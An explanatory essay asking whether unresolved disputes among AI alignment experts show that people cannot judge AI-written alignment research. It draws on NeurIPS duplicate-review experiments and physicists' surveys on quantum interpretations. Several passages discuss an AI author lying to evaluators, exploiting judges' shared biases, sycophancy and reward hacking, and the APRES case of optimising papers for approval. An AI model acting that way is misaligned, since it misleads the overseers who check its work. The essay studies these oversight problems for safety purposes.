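# What Disagreement Among AI Alignment Experts Shows About People's Ability to Judge Arguments

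## The inference from expert disagreement, and four rival explanations

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. They have disagreed for years about basic questions, such as how hard the problem is and whether experiments on present systems reveal much about later ones. Two of the best-known positions belong to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. Christiano, who helped develop methods for training language models on human ratings, thinks a catastrophe is a serious risk but not the most likely outcome.

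Many developers hope that AIs will do much of the work of alignment research. Someone would then have to check that work, which means deciding whether an argument or a piece of research is good after someone else has produced it (also called evaluation or verification). Some participants in the alignment disputes think people could not do this. They argue that the long record of unsettled disputes shows that people cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, even when honest humans make them. Whether this conclusion follows depends a good deal on why the experts disagree.

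### Why automated alignment research needs checkers

The case for handing alignment research to AIs is mostly about time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that learning to safely build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that people may need the results quickly. If AIs speed up the development of more capable AI while a few humans still do the safety research, those humans will probably run out of time. Carlsmith proposes an intermediate goal, an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would meet that description, and he thinks it is plausibly much easier.

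Companies have made such plans. In 2023 OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team meant to align superintelligence within four years. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the resources but doubted the plan. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* is harsher, arguing that companies that intend to let AI solve alignment have admitted they cannot solve it themselves and are staking everything on a technique nobody has ever used.

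Developers can train an AI directly on checkers' verdicts about its work. Even if they do not, they need checkers to judge whether the work is any good before they can improve the process that produced it. Carlsmith lists several problems that arise when checking is poor, even if the AI has no hidden agenda. The AI may play to the evaluators' biases (sycophancy) or cheat the test (reward hacking), or the evaluators may not know what to think of the output, which he calls cluelessness. *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us?* adds that the result depends on whether the people at a company could judge alignment proposals, and would heed warning signs, before any automation began.

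People can check a piece of work by examining the work itself or by considering its source. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can ask about the professors' reputation and the peer review. Most checking combines the two. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because the details fit together and partly because an ordinary suspect could hardly invent so many of them. The second reason wouldn't apply to a superintelligent suspect. Researchers usually have good grounds to think that a human colleague is trying to do good research. Carlsmith expects such grounds to be harder to find with AIs, so that researchers will have to rely more on examining the work itself.

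AI can also help with the reading, through methods called scalable oversight, which use AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. One such method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge. Nobody knows how difficult the work can be before these methods stop helping. Carlsmith doubts that a large crowd of untrained online workers could assess new research in string theory, however well AIs debated it. But Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that the basic methods had worked better than he expected, though researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

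The trouble is greatest on fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some alignment research consists of experiments that other researchers can repeat, but people must judge conceptual research by thinking and arguing, because neither experiment nor formal proof can test it in time.

### The inference as its proponents state it

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in a 2023 podcast interview. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, had suggested that people could check AIs' alignment proposals, because in most fields it is easier to verify a solution than to find one. Yudkowsky denied that this holds for alignment and gave two reasons. The first is that a proposal can pass every test people can run while the AI is too weak to hurt them, and then fail once the AI is strong. The second, which Carlsmith quotes in a footnote, is the inference from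 disagreement. Yudkowsky said that effective altruists (members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, many of whom work on AI risk) had been arguing for ten years about whether to believe him or Christiano. Both men are human and, he believes, honest, and still "people can't figure out who's right". He thinks an AI would be harder to judge, because it would have an alien mind and might be lying.

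Later in the interview he added that if people trained an AI by voting its alignment ideas up or down, the AI would learn to exploit the voters. He sees other people fall for arguments that would not fool him, and infers that he too must be falling for some without noticing. He made an exception for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, where he said people can see the results and verify that they are good. He wanted billions of dollars in prizes for it. So even his pessimism covers only part of alignment research, chiefly claims that some method will keep working when the AI is much smarter than its makers.

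In a 2025 comment, Yudkowsky turned the inference into a thought experiment about training. Suppose that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, had wanted an AI that would say honestly whether the funder's expectation of human-level AI around 2050 rested on groundless thinking and social conformity. Suppose also that whenever the funder held an essay contest on its own mistakes, the judges gave the prize to an essay reassuring it that the risk was even smaller than it thought. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could use those verdicts to produce an AI with better opinions than the judges. Ordinary machine learning lets developers go from "we can verify that this problem was solved" to "we can train an AI to solve it", but where the verification is bad, the AI learns to satisfy the bad verifier. He said that MIRI would face exactly the same difficulty.

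Open Philanthropy held such a contest in 2023 and received 135 submissions. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists six prize-winning entries, including one arguing that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, one putting the default chance of deceptive AI below 1%, and one arguing that training AI by imitation is probably safe. The judges had asked for challenges to their own view, and Schukraft explains that they sometimes rewarded an essay for arguing crisply towards a conclusion they rejected. This is to the judges' credit, since it shows they could tell a useful argument from a true conclusion. But an AI rewarded according to the list of winners would still learn to write reassuring essays, because the list does not record which conclusions the judges believed.

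Written out as premises, the inference runs roughly as follows, with the weak steps marked.

1. Informed and honest experts have argued for years about basic alignment questions without settling them.
2. Onlookers who have followed the argument cannot tell which expert is right.
3. Therefore people cannot reliably tell good alignment arguments from bad ones. (Weak. This follows only if poor judgement is what keeps the dispute open, and only if failure on the largest questions carries over to smaller ones.)
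4. AIs that do alignment research will produce arguments of the same kind, and may be trying to mislead. (Weak in its first half, since much alignment research reports experiments.)
5. If judges often reward the wrong arguments, training on their verdicts teaches an AI to please the judges.
6. Therefore people cannot safely rely on AIs for alignment research. (Weak. Checkers can also use evidence about the AI itself, and help from other AIs.)

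The claim about training on bad verdicts is the strongest part, and it is not specific to alignment. The possibility that the AI lies is also separate from disagreement, since an AI might deceive alignment experts even if they agreed about everything. The disagreement adds the inference from "experts have not settled alignment disputes" to "people cannot reliably check AI-written alignment arguments".

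### What people have observed

That inference draws on three observations that people often treat as one: the experts do not reach agreement, onlookers cannot tell who is right, and nobody can check a given step of an argument.

Yudkowsky and his main critics have not converged. MIRI has published largely unedited chat logs from late 2021 in which he argues with Christiano and several others. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) lists more than twenty disagreements, but only after 19 substantial agreements. One of these is that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. In the discussion that followed, Christiano put the chance of losing control in this way closer to 20% than to Yudkowsky's near-certainty, a large gap even though both think the danger is grave.

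Experts' failure to converge is poor evidence about how well onlookers can judge the arguments. Some people who believe in a flat earth never change their minds, but nobody concludes from this that the shape of the earth is hard to check. Carlsmith makes a similar point about physics and biology, where one could also ask whose standard counts, but few people worry about it.

The claim that onlookers cannot tell who is right could mean that each onlooker is unsure, or that different onlookers are sure of different winners, in which case some of them must be wrong. A judge who admits to being unsure will delay good research but will not approve a bad argument. A judge who is confidently wrong will approve one, and training on that verdict then reinforces the error. Carlsmith distinguishes the two cases as cluelessness and sycophancy. Yudkowsky does not distinguish them in his interview remark,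 and a decade of argument among effective altruists is compatible with either.

The long dispute supplies much less evidence about whether people can check a single step of an argument. For example, in the first disagreement on his list, Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second. A careful reader can check whether Yudkowsky's text conflates them without knowing how hard alignment is.

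Some writers now arrange their arguments with this in mind. *Against Muddling Through*, a 2025 series of posts against plans that leave most alignment work to AIs, splits its case into seven claims with a post for each. Every post ends with a guess at the likely cruxes, which are claims that would change a person's position in the dispute if they changed their mind about them. A reader can accept the claim that goodness is a smaller target than intelligence but reject the claim that AI companies lack the tools to correct course. Splitting up the case doesn't make every claim testable, since one of the seven is a forecast that no AI will be smart enough to solve alignment and yet too dumb to rebel. Still, a judge in a debate between two AIs might only have to rule on the one step where they disagree, whereas an executive who receives a finished argument for releasing a system has to weigh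 all of it. An inability to pick the winner between Yudkowsky and Christiano is therefore much more direct evidence about the executive's task than about the judge's.

### A narrower version of the doubt

Carlsmith draws a more careful lesson from the same history. Researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, which makes it hard to rely on direct human judgement even if the goal is only to match top human experts. Otherwise, that judgement might nearly be enough, because it is how the field now decides whose work is best. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, whose writer thinks highly of Christiano, questions his research programme and reports very little work anywhere that gets at the core of the problem. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties. A developer who wants research at the level of top experts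 must therefore ask, in Carlsmith's words, "top-human-expert alignment research according to who?". An AI trained to Christiano's standard could well produce work that Yudkowsky considers worthless.

This doubt is milder than Yudkowsky's. It implies only that the field has no agreed standard to train towards, not that anybody's judgement is bad. A developer could train to one school of thought's standard, but would then inherit that school's mistakes.

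Carlsmith also worries that the disagreement might persist even after vastly more research by humans. Some people, possibly including the ones who make the decisions, could then remain wrong about alignment however much time and coordination they had. That would be a problem with human-level research itself, and it would affect a slow programme run entirely by humans as much as one run by AIs. He therefore counts it as a reason to think that expert-level AI research might not be enough, rather than a reason to think that nobody can build an AI that does such research. He also notes that the field is young, so its present disputes are an unreliable guide to what more work would settle.

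Anyone who thinks human researchers could solve alignment on their own already assumes that humans can recognise a solution. They cannot easily also argue from expert disagreement that humans are unable to judge alignment research, unless their argument rests on the AI's dishonesty. Yudkowsky does not hold both views. In the 2023 interview he had little hope for ordinary human research either, and wanted governments to halt AI development while scientists looked for ways to make people smarter.

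### Four explanations for lasting disagreement

Experts may disagree because of underdetermination, which means that the available evidence and reasoning fit more than one answer, so competent judges can differ without any error in reasoning. Corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, is an example. MIRI looked for a coherent formula for it and failed. Yudkowsky takes the failure as a sign that the idea is close to unworkable. Christiano thinks it shows little, because society has spent very little effort on alignment in total, and because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. Both readings fit what happened. Christiano also gives a reason to expect many such cases. People usually settle disputes about method by seeing what works, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving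 alignment, so failures may not settle the dispute until too late. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), from the camp opposed to Yudkowsky, criticize his recent book with Nate Soares for its lack of evidence.

If underdetermination is the main cause of the disagreement, the parties should be able to agree on what results would change their minds, and each such result should settle the part of the dispute it bears on and leave the rest open. A judge who looks at the same argument twice should also give the same verdict. Underdetermination explains the spread of opinion in the alignment dispute better than it explains why some participants are nearly certain, since someone who knows that the evidence allows several answers should hold a middling probability.

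A second possibility is that the judges are unreliable, meaning that their verdicts often don't match the quality of the argument. This can come from noise, where verdicts vary for no good reason, or from bias, where they lean one way. The panel in Yudkowsky's thought experiment is biased. Christiano makes a similar charge against Yudkowsky himself, citing his wrong prediction that physicists would turn out to be mistaken about the Higgs boson as a reason to distrust his confidence about how science works. One wrong prediction proves little, but a judge could be rated on a long enough record of right and wrong predictions.

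An experimenter can look for several signs that judges are unreliable. The same person may reverse a verdict on a second reading, or two panels may pick different winners from the same entries. Verdicts may change with the author's name, and judges may miss errors planted on purpose. If poor judgement keeps opinions apart, better judges should also agree more, so superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events, should end up closer together than other people do. But panels can pick different winners without making mistakes if their judges weigh kinds of research differently. Schukraft writes that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners in the 2023 contest because many kinds of research are valuable.

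Opinions may also cluster through sorting, because people join, leave and trust communities partly based on what they already believe. Money and reputation can then give them reasons to stay. Barnett and colleagues begin their essay by saying that critics accuse their work of destroying the world. Anyone facing that accusation has an obvious interest in the critics being wrong, and the critics have an interest in their own life's work being needed. Social pressure can also affect which opinions become public. After Christiano published his list, another researcher disclosed a private list of disagreements with Yudkowsky that overlapped with it a good deal. Several commenters said that fear of a hostile reception kept people from publishing such things, while another guessed that more ordinary reasons mattered more.

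If sorting explains the disagreement, an outsider should be able to predict someone's view of alignment from their employer and friends, and newcomers should share their recruiters' opinions before they have studied the question. Opinions on logically separate questions should also be correlated, though honest reasoning can produce the same correlation. For example, the single belief that AI ability will jump suddenly gives someone good reason to distrust both early experiments and gradual plans.

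The remaining explanation is that the parties reason well but disagree because of a hidden crux assumption, which is a crux they have not stated or noticed. Christiano seems to have found one in his fourth disagreement. He writes that Yudkowsky "appears" to expect AI systems to improve themselves extremely fast before they can make superhuman contributions to other fields, including alignment research. Christiano finds this expectation mostly unjustified, and adds that if Yudkowsky does not hold it, then Yudkowsky's arguments about the problem humans have to solve appear to be wrong. After years of argument, including long written exchanges between the two, Christiano still had to guess whether Yudkowsky held the premise on which Yudkowsky's case depended.

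If hidden assumptions cause the disagreement, each side will find its own argument valid and the other side's irrelevant. Once someone states the assumption, either one side should change its view or the dispute should move to a narrower question that both sides recognise as the real one. If these assumptions have been stated and the dispute hasn't changed, this explanation is much less plausible.

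All four explanations can be partly true of the same dispute. The judges in Open Philanthropy's contest disagreed among themselves before they read any entries. Their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Evidence on the question is thin enough to permit that range. Unstated assumptions about how fast AI would improve could account for a lot of it, and some of it may be noise in how people turn a vague worry into a number. Sorting probably narrowed the range, since colleagues at one funder are likely to be more alike than strangers. The range alone is not enough to tell how much each explanation contributed, but asking the same people again some months later, without showing them their first answers, would at least show how much of it was noise.

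## What repeated peer review shows about unreliable judges

If two panels pick different winners from the same entries, the judges may be unreliable, or they may value different things. Machine learning researchers have measured how often such disagreements happen in their own field. They publish much of their work at conferences, where several reviewers score each paper and an area chair (a more senior researcher) weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, has twice sent a random sample of papers to two separate committees.

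### The experiments of 2014 and 2021

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back on the first experiment, which they ran as chairs of the 2014 programme. They had two committees review the same papers, about 10% of the 1,678 submissions. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, but assigned area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. The area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but the reviewers did not. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They made opposite decisions on the other 43, or 25.9%.

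Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would have disagreed on 37.5% of them. (The first accepts a paper and the second rejects it with probability 1/4 × 3/4, and the reverse is equally likely.) The real committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or about 26%, which is better than chance but not by a wide margin. Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median guess in a public forecasting contest was around 30%. People were surprised that each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. The number of disagreements was large relative to the 43 or 44 papers that each committee accepted. With so few accepted papers, the true share accepted by both could be anywhere from about 38% to 64%.

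The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on 882 papers. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. Random committees with the same acceptance rates would have disagreed on 35.1%. Again, a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The small improvement on 2014 may not be real. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points out that authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers, so the committees could not disagree on those. Without them the rate is 26.6%.

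Nobody seems to have run the experiment a third time. Huang, writing in October 2026, counts only these two direct measurements, and uses public scores from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, to estimate the same rate of disagreement. The method separates the variation in scores between papers from the variation between reviewers of one paper, and then simulates two committees. The estimated disagreement is 20–25% for the years 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. These figures are probably a little low, because the method gives 21.9% when Huang applies it to the conditions of the 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper, while the measured figure was 26.6%. NeurIPS ran a randomised experiment on reviewing in 2026, but it varied whether reviewers could get help from a language model and did not send papers to two committees.

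### What disagreement alone can prove

Suppose for the moment that every paper has a right decision. When two committees disagree about a paper, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If they disagree on a share *d* of the papers and are both wrong on a share *s*, their two error rates add up to *d* + 2*s*, so

average error = *d*/2 + *s*.

Since *s* cannot be negative, the average error is at least *d*/2, or 11.5% for 2021, however the committees reach their decisions. This result is weak because the committees could both be wrong on anywhere from none to all of the papers they agree about. A disagreement of 23% is therefore compatible with any average error between 11.5% and 88.5%.

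Getting a single figure requires an assumption about *s*. The simplest model gives both committees the same probability *p* of being right on any paper and treats their errors as independent. They disagree when one is right and the other wrong, so

*d* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), and therefore *p* = (1 + √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2.

The equation has a second solution, with a minus sign before the root, in which the committees are wrong more often than right, and disagreement alone cannot rule that out either.

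| | 2014 | 2021 | 2021 without withdrawn papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 | 764 |
| Opposite decisions (*d*) | 25.9% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| Opposite decisions by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Lowest possible average error (*d*/2) | 13.0% | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy in the equal-accuracy model (*p*) | 84.7% | 86.7% | 84.2% |

An accuracy of 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because the same formula gives about 77% for committees that accept papers at random at the 2021 rate. If two such committees each accept a share *a* of the papers, they disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them, and the model's estimate of their accuracy is 1 − *a*. This estimate is misleading because the model assumes that a committee is as accurate on good papers as on bad ones. A committee that accepts a random 23% of papers judges about 77% of the bad ones correctly but only 23% of the good ones.

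Suppose instead that the share of papers that deserve acceptance equals the share the committees accept, and that the two committees' errors are independent among the good papers and among the bad ones. The 2021 numbers then imply that a committee accepts about 68% of the good papers and 9% of the bad ones. It is still right on a little over 85% of all papers, but it rejects nearly a third of the good ones, and nearly a third of those it accepts are bad. A rerun would replace about half of the accepted papers, not just the bad third, because the second committee also makes mistakes.

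NeurIPS chose its duplicate papers at random, so the 23% disagreement rate is an estimate for submissions in general. The famous alignment disputes, however, are famous because experts disagree about them. We therefore can't infer much from them about how often experts would disagree over an ordinary alignment argument.

### Whether "accept or reject" has a right answer

Some papers probably have no right decision, so neither committee has to be wrong when they disagree, and the *d*/2 bound fails. The 2014 scoring instructions allowed for such papers. A score of 6 out of 10 meant that the reviewer leaned towards accepting the paper but thought that leaving it out "would be no great loss", and a 5 meant that the reviewer leaned just as mildly towards rejecting it. If, say, half of the disagreements in 2021 concerned borderline papers like these, the minimum average error would fall from 11.5%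 to about 6%, because one committee would still be wrong in each of the other disagreements.

Reviewers can also disagree because quality has several parts. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of three terms: one shared by all the paper's reviewers, one for how generous the reviewer generally is, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. After they removed the generosity term, the shared term and the remainder had almost the same variance (1.28 and 1.27). They call the remainder subjective. It would include a misread proof as well as a considered preference for originality over rigour, and the scores do not show how much of it is error.

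Limited space would be another reason two committees could disagree without either being wrong. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS chairs, who accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, write that space had a negligible role compared with scientific merit. They were trying to hold papers to the standard of earlier years, so whether to accept a paper had a right answer, at least for papers well above or well below that standard. They also reversed some decisions for reasons other than merit, including 11 cases in which a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

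Smaller questions are easier to mark right or wrong. For example, we can check whether a paper cites a certain earlier work, even though there may be no correct decision on whether to accept it. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split the reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into single claims. Only about a third of the claims also came up in the other committee's reviews, and 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. They estimate that a reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that similar reviewers would eventually find in a paper. Much of the disagreement between committees may therefore come from reviewers noticing different things rather than contradicting each other about the same thing. That is a milder problem, and more reviewers or more time would help with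 it.

The reviewers also made plain mistakes. A language model compared their claims with the text of 101 of the papers and found that the text contradicted 18.2% of the concrete claims. Some of these claims may have been correct when written, because Liu and colleagues had only the final versions of the papers, and 89% of the contradicted claims (of all types) assumed that something was missing, which an author could have added after reading the review.

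### Agreement without accuracy

Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal, because two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still be bad judges. Under the equal-accuracy model, these committees would score 100%, as would two committees that rejected every paper.

Checking the reviewers' judgment requires an outside standard, and Cortes and Lawrence tried citations. Seven years after the conference, they found no significant correlation between review scores and citations on a logarithmic scale among all 414 accepted papers (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). They also traced 680 of the rejected papers, where the correlation was weak but real, at 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad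 at recognizing strong ones.

The second half of that claim is a bit strong. Accepted papers all have high scores, and a correlation tends to shrink when one variable varies little. Citations also depend on fashion and on the size of a subfield, and reviewers in 2014 were told to judge impact separately from quality. Their impact scores correlated with the citations of accepted papers, but only at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a stronger correlation, 0.25, possibly because clear papers make reviewers confident and also attract readers. Human review scores also predicted citations poorly in *APRES* (2026), where a prediction based on them missed by nearly 5 citations on average, compared with 5.3 from guessing the average for every paper.

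Liu and colleagues could test the value of agreement more directly, because they had both committees' claims and a verdict on each. Criticisms that both committees made were right no more often than criticisms that only one made, which is evidence against the common practice of trusting a criticism because several people made it independently. The area chairs nevertheless relied on agreement. They mentioned an issue in their decision notes 5.7% of the time when a single reviewer raised it, and 56.5% of the time when three or more did. Whether the issue was correct made no visible difference to how often they mentioned it.

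### Noise and shared bias

Agreement is poor evidence of accuracy when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that *N* judges each report the true quality of a paper plus two errors, one that all of them share and one of their own. If the shared error is *b* and the individual errors are independent with variance σ², the expected squared error of the judges' average is

σ²/*N* + *b*².

Doubling the number of judges halves the first term, which is noise, but adding judges does not reduce the second, which comes from shared bias.

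Yes-or-no decisions behave in much the same way. In the equal-accuracy model, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time with three committees and 98% with five. An experiment with two committees cannot distinguish this model from one in which all committees make the same mistake on 10% of the papers and are independent on the rest. In that second model, the 23% disagreement of 2021 implies that a single committee is right on only 76% of papers, and a majority can never be right on more than 90%, however many committees vote.

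Liu and colleagues show the trade-off between the two kinds of error in a simulation with language models as reviewers. Giving every reviewer the same 100-item checklist cut the squared error of a single reviewer's score from 0.82 to 0.21. But the checklist also shifted everyone's scores slightly in the same direction, and with about ten reviewers, committees were equally accurate with and without it. They define a paper's true score as the average that a large pool of reviewers would give it without a checklist, so a bias shared by the whole pool counts as part of the true score. A real panel could share such a bias, and no disagreement would reveal it.

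Peer reviewers share biases. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an experiment at the 2017 WSDM conference, in which reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions more than reviewers who could not. It also recounts a 1982 study in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve articles to the psychology journals that had published them, after replacing the authors' affiliations with obscure invented ones. Nine went through review again, and the journals rejected eight of those. Bias against unknown institutions would explain this, but prestigious journals reject most submissions, so noise could account for many of the rejections.

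Language models may now be leading reviewers to share new errors. Semafor reported that AI had probably written 21% of the reviews at one AI conference in 2025. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied more than 125,000 paper-review pairs and found that reviews written with a language model's help were more lenient towards weaker papers. Reviewers who consult the same model are no longer independent judges. Having people review the reviews may not solve this, since an evaluation cited in *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) found much the same inconsistencies and biases there as in peer review itself.

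### Authors that learn from the verdicts

When a developer trains an AI author to please judges, the judges' independent errors mostly cancel over many verdicts because they favour no particular kind of paper. Their main effect is that the developer has to collect more verdicts. A bias that the judges share favours the same features every time, so it doesn't cancel. If judges tend to reward confident prose or familiar conclusions, the AI scores higher for supplying them, whether or not the research improves, and further training widens the gap between score and quality.

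Noise still does harm when someone picks the best of many entries. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, when one reviewer scores a paper two points above average, only about one of those points, on average, comes from the part of the score that all reviewers share. The rest is that reviewer's taste or luck. If someone commissions a thousand AI-written proposals and keeps the one with the highest score, a second panel will probably score it lower. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* likewise suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. A second panel exposes this kind of luck because its random errors are independent of the first panel's, but it would not expose a bias that both panels share.

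*APRES* includes a mild example of an AI optimised for approval. An AI searched for edits to machine learning papers that would raise a score designed to predict citations. It was instructed to improve only the presentation and could not change the tables of results. Three people with training in machine learning then compared each of 364 papers with its rewritten version, without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the rewrite in 287 cases. All three preferred it in 48% of cases, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

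The judges may well have been right, since a clearer paper is a better paper. But the experiments had not changed, and the score the AI was trying to raise went up about as much for papers reviewers had clearly rejected as for borderline ones. A developer who read the votes as evidence of better research would have been mistaken, and asking thirty judges per paper instead of three would only have made that developer more confident. To find the mistake, the developer would need evidence other than the votes, such as whether the same judges notice an error deliberately put into the text.

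## Disagreement among physicists about what quantum mechanics means

Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at very small scales, implies about the world. They agree about how to calculate its predictions, which experimenters have tested for a century. Reviewers who disagree about a conference paper may simply be judging it badly, but that explanation is much less plausible for these physicists.

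### What the interpretations disagree about

Quantum mechanics describes an electron, or any other system, with a mathematical object called the wavefunction. Schrödinger's equation describes how the wavefunction changes over time, and a separate rule uses the wavefunction to give the probabilities of measurement results. An unmeasured electron can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states such as "spin up" and "spin down". If the measuring device also obeys Schrödinger's equation, it should end up in a superposition of showing "up" and showing "down", but people only ever see it show one or the other.

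*Scientific realism and underdetermination in quantum theory* (Egg and Saatsi, 2021) presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: the wavefunction describes a system completely, it always obeys an equation like Schrödinger's, and measurements have definite outcomes. Supporters of many worlds deny that a measurement has only one outcome. They think every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch of the universe. In pilot-wave theory, also called Bohmian mechanics, the wavefunction guides particles but doesn't describe them completely, because they also have definite positions. Objective collapse theories modify Schrödinger's equation so that superpositions of large objects collapse into a single state on their own.

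In the Copenhagen interpretation, which most textbooks roughly follow, the wavefunction collapses when someone makes a measurement, but nobody has said precisely what counts as a measurement. Many of its supporters don't mind, because they regard the wavefunction as information about a system rather than a physical thing, an idea that epistemic interpretations make explicit.

On the usual view, no experiment could distinguish Copenhagen, many worlds and pilot-wave theory. Because pilot-wave theory adds an equation, *Another 100 Years of Quantum Interpretation?* (2025) classes it as a new theory, but one without new testable predictions. Objective collapse theories do predict slightly different results, though the differences are very hard to measure.

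### Nature's survey of physicists

In 2025 the journal Nature emailed a survey to more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and also invited people at a centenary meeting on the island of Heligoland to take it. It received 1,101 responses, from about 7% of those asked. Gibney (2025) reports in *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* that no view had a majority. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) describes an open online survey that Physics Magazine ran the same year, with 1,675 respondents.

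| View | What happens in a measurement | Predictions | Nature | Physics Magazine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | The wavefunction collapses | Standard | 36% | 35.7% |
| Epistemic | The observer's information changes | Standard | 17% | 9.2% (QBism only) |
| Many worlds | The universe branches | Standard | 15% | 11.0% |
| Pilot wave | The device reveals a state that was already definite | Standard | 7% | 5.8% |
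| Objective collapse | The device is large enough to trigger a collapse | Slightly different | 4% | 6.5% |

The two surveys found similar support for Copenhagen, but both relied on volunteers, so both may over-represent people who care about the question. Nature's figure for many worlds also includes an option called consistent histories, and the journal later said it should not have grouped the two.

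Only 24% of respondents to Nature's survey were confident that their chosen interpretation was correct. The rest considered it adequate, or just the best they knew of. Even the Copenhagen supporters disagreed about the wavefunction, with 29% saying it represents something real and 63% saying it represents only information.

Such modesty fits underdetermination, unlike the near-certainty of some people in the alignment dispute.

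### Agreement about calculations and experiments

Jedlička, Kos and colleagues (2025) compare polls since 1997 in *Has Anything Changed?* and find no consensus beyond the accepted mathematics and undisputed experimental results. That is still a lot of agreement. A supporter of many worlds and a supporter of Copenhagen can check each other's calculations and will find the same mistakes. These checks don't settle which interpretation is right, because both interpretations pass them all.

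Physics shows that a community can check arguments very well and still disagree about a question for decades, so disagreement alone doesn't show that its members check arguments badly. But the example of physics doesn't show that alignment researchers are good judges. We know physicists are competent because experiments keep confirming their calculations. Alignment researchers have no comparable record on the questions they dispute most.

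### Experiments that could decide

One objection is that some of these interpretations are testable, so physicists may disagree only because the physics is unfinished. Objective collapse is testable. In a model named after Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose, gravity makes superpositions of heavy objects unstable. Diósi's equations include random noise that jostles particles, which should make charged particles emit faint radiation. In 2021 physicists reported a search for this radiation with a germanium detector in the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy.

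The expected number of events depends on a length *R*₀, which is roughly how far the model smears out each particle's mass:

expected events = *a* / *R*₀³, with *a* ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ m³ for this experiment.

Penrose's reasoning gives *R*₀ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹² m for germanium, so the detector should have registered about 144,000 events from the radiation the model predicts. It registered 576 events of all kinds, and the physicists had expected about 506 from known background sources. They concluded that *R*₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ m, about eleven times Penrose's value. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025), which uses data from a dark-matter detector, has since raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m.

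*Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), which Diósi co-wrote, confirms that the experiment excluded the combination of his equations with Penrose's value of *R*₀. The paper adds that the experiment did not exclude larger values of *R*₀, other kinds of noise, or Penrose's basic idea, which predicts no radiation until someone supplies equations for the collapse. Others had shortened the result to "gravity-related collapse is ruled out". As underdetermination predicts, the experiment settled only the part of the dispute it tested, and even Diósi accepts that result.

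If an experimenter detected a spontaneous collapse, that would be strong evidence against many worlds and pilot-wave theory, since neither predicts one. If experimenters keep finding none, their results won't favor any one of the views that make the standard predictions over the others.

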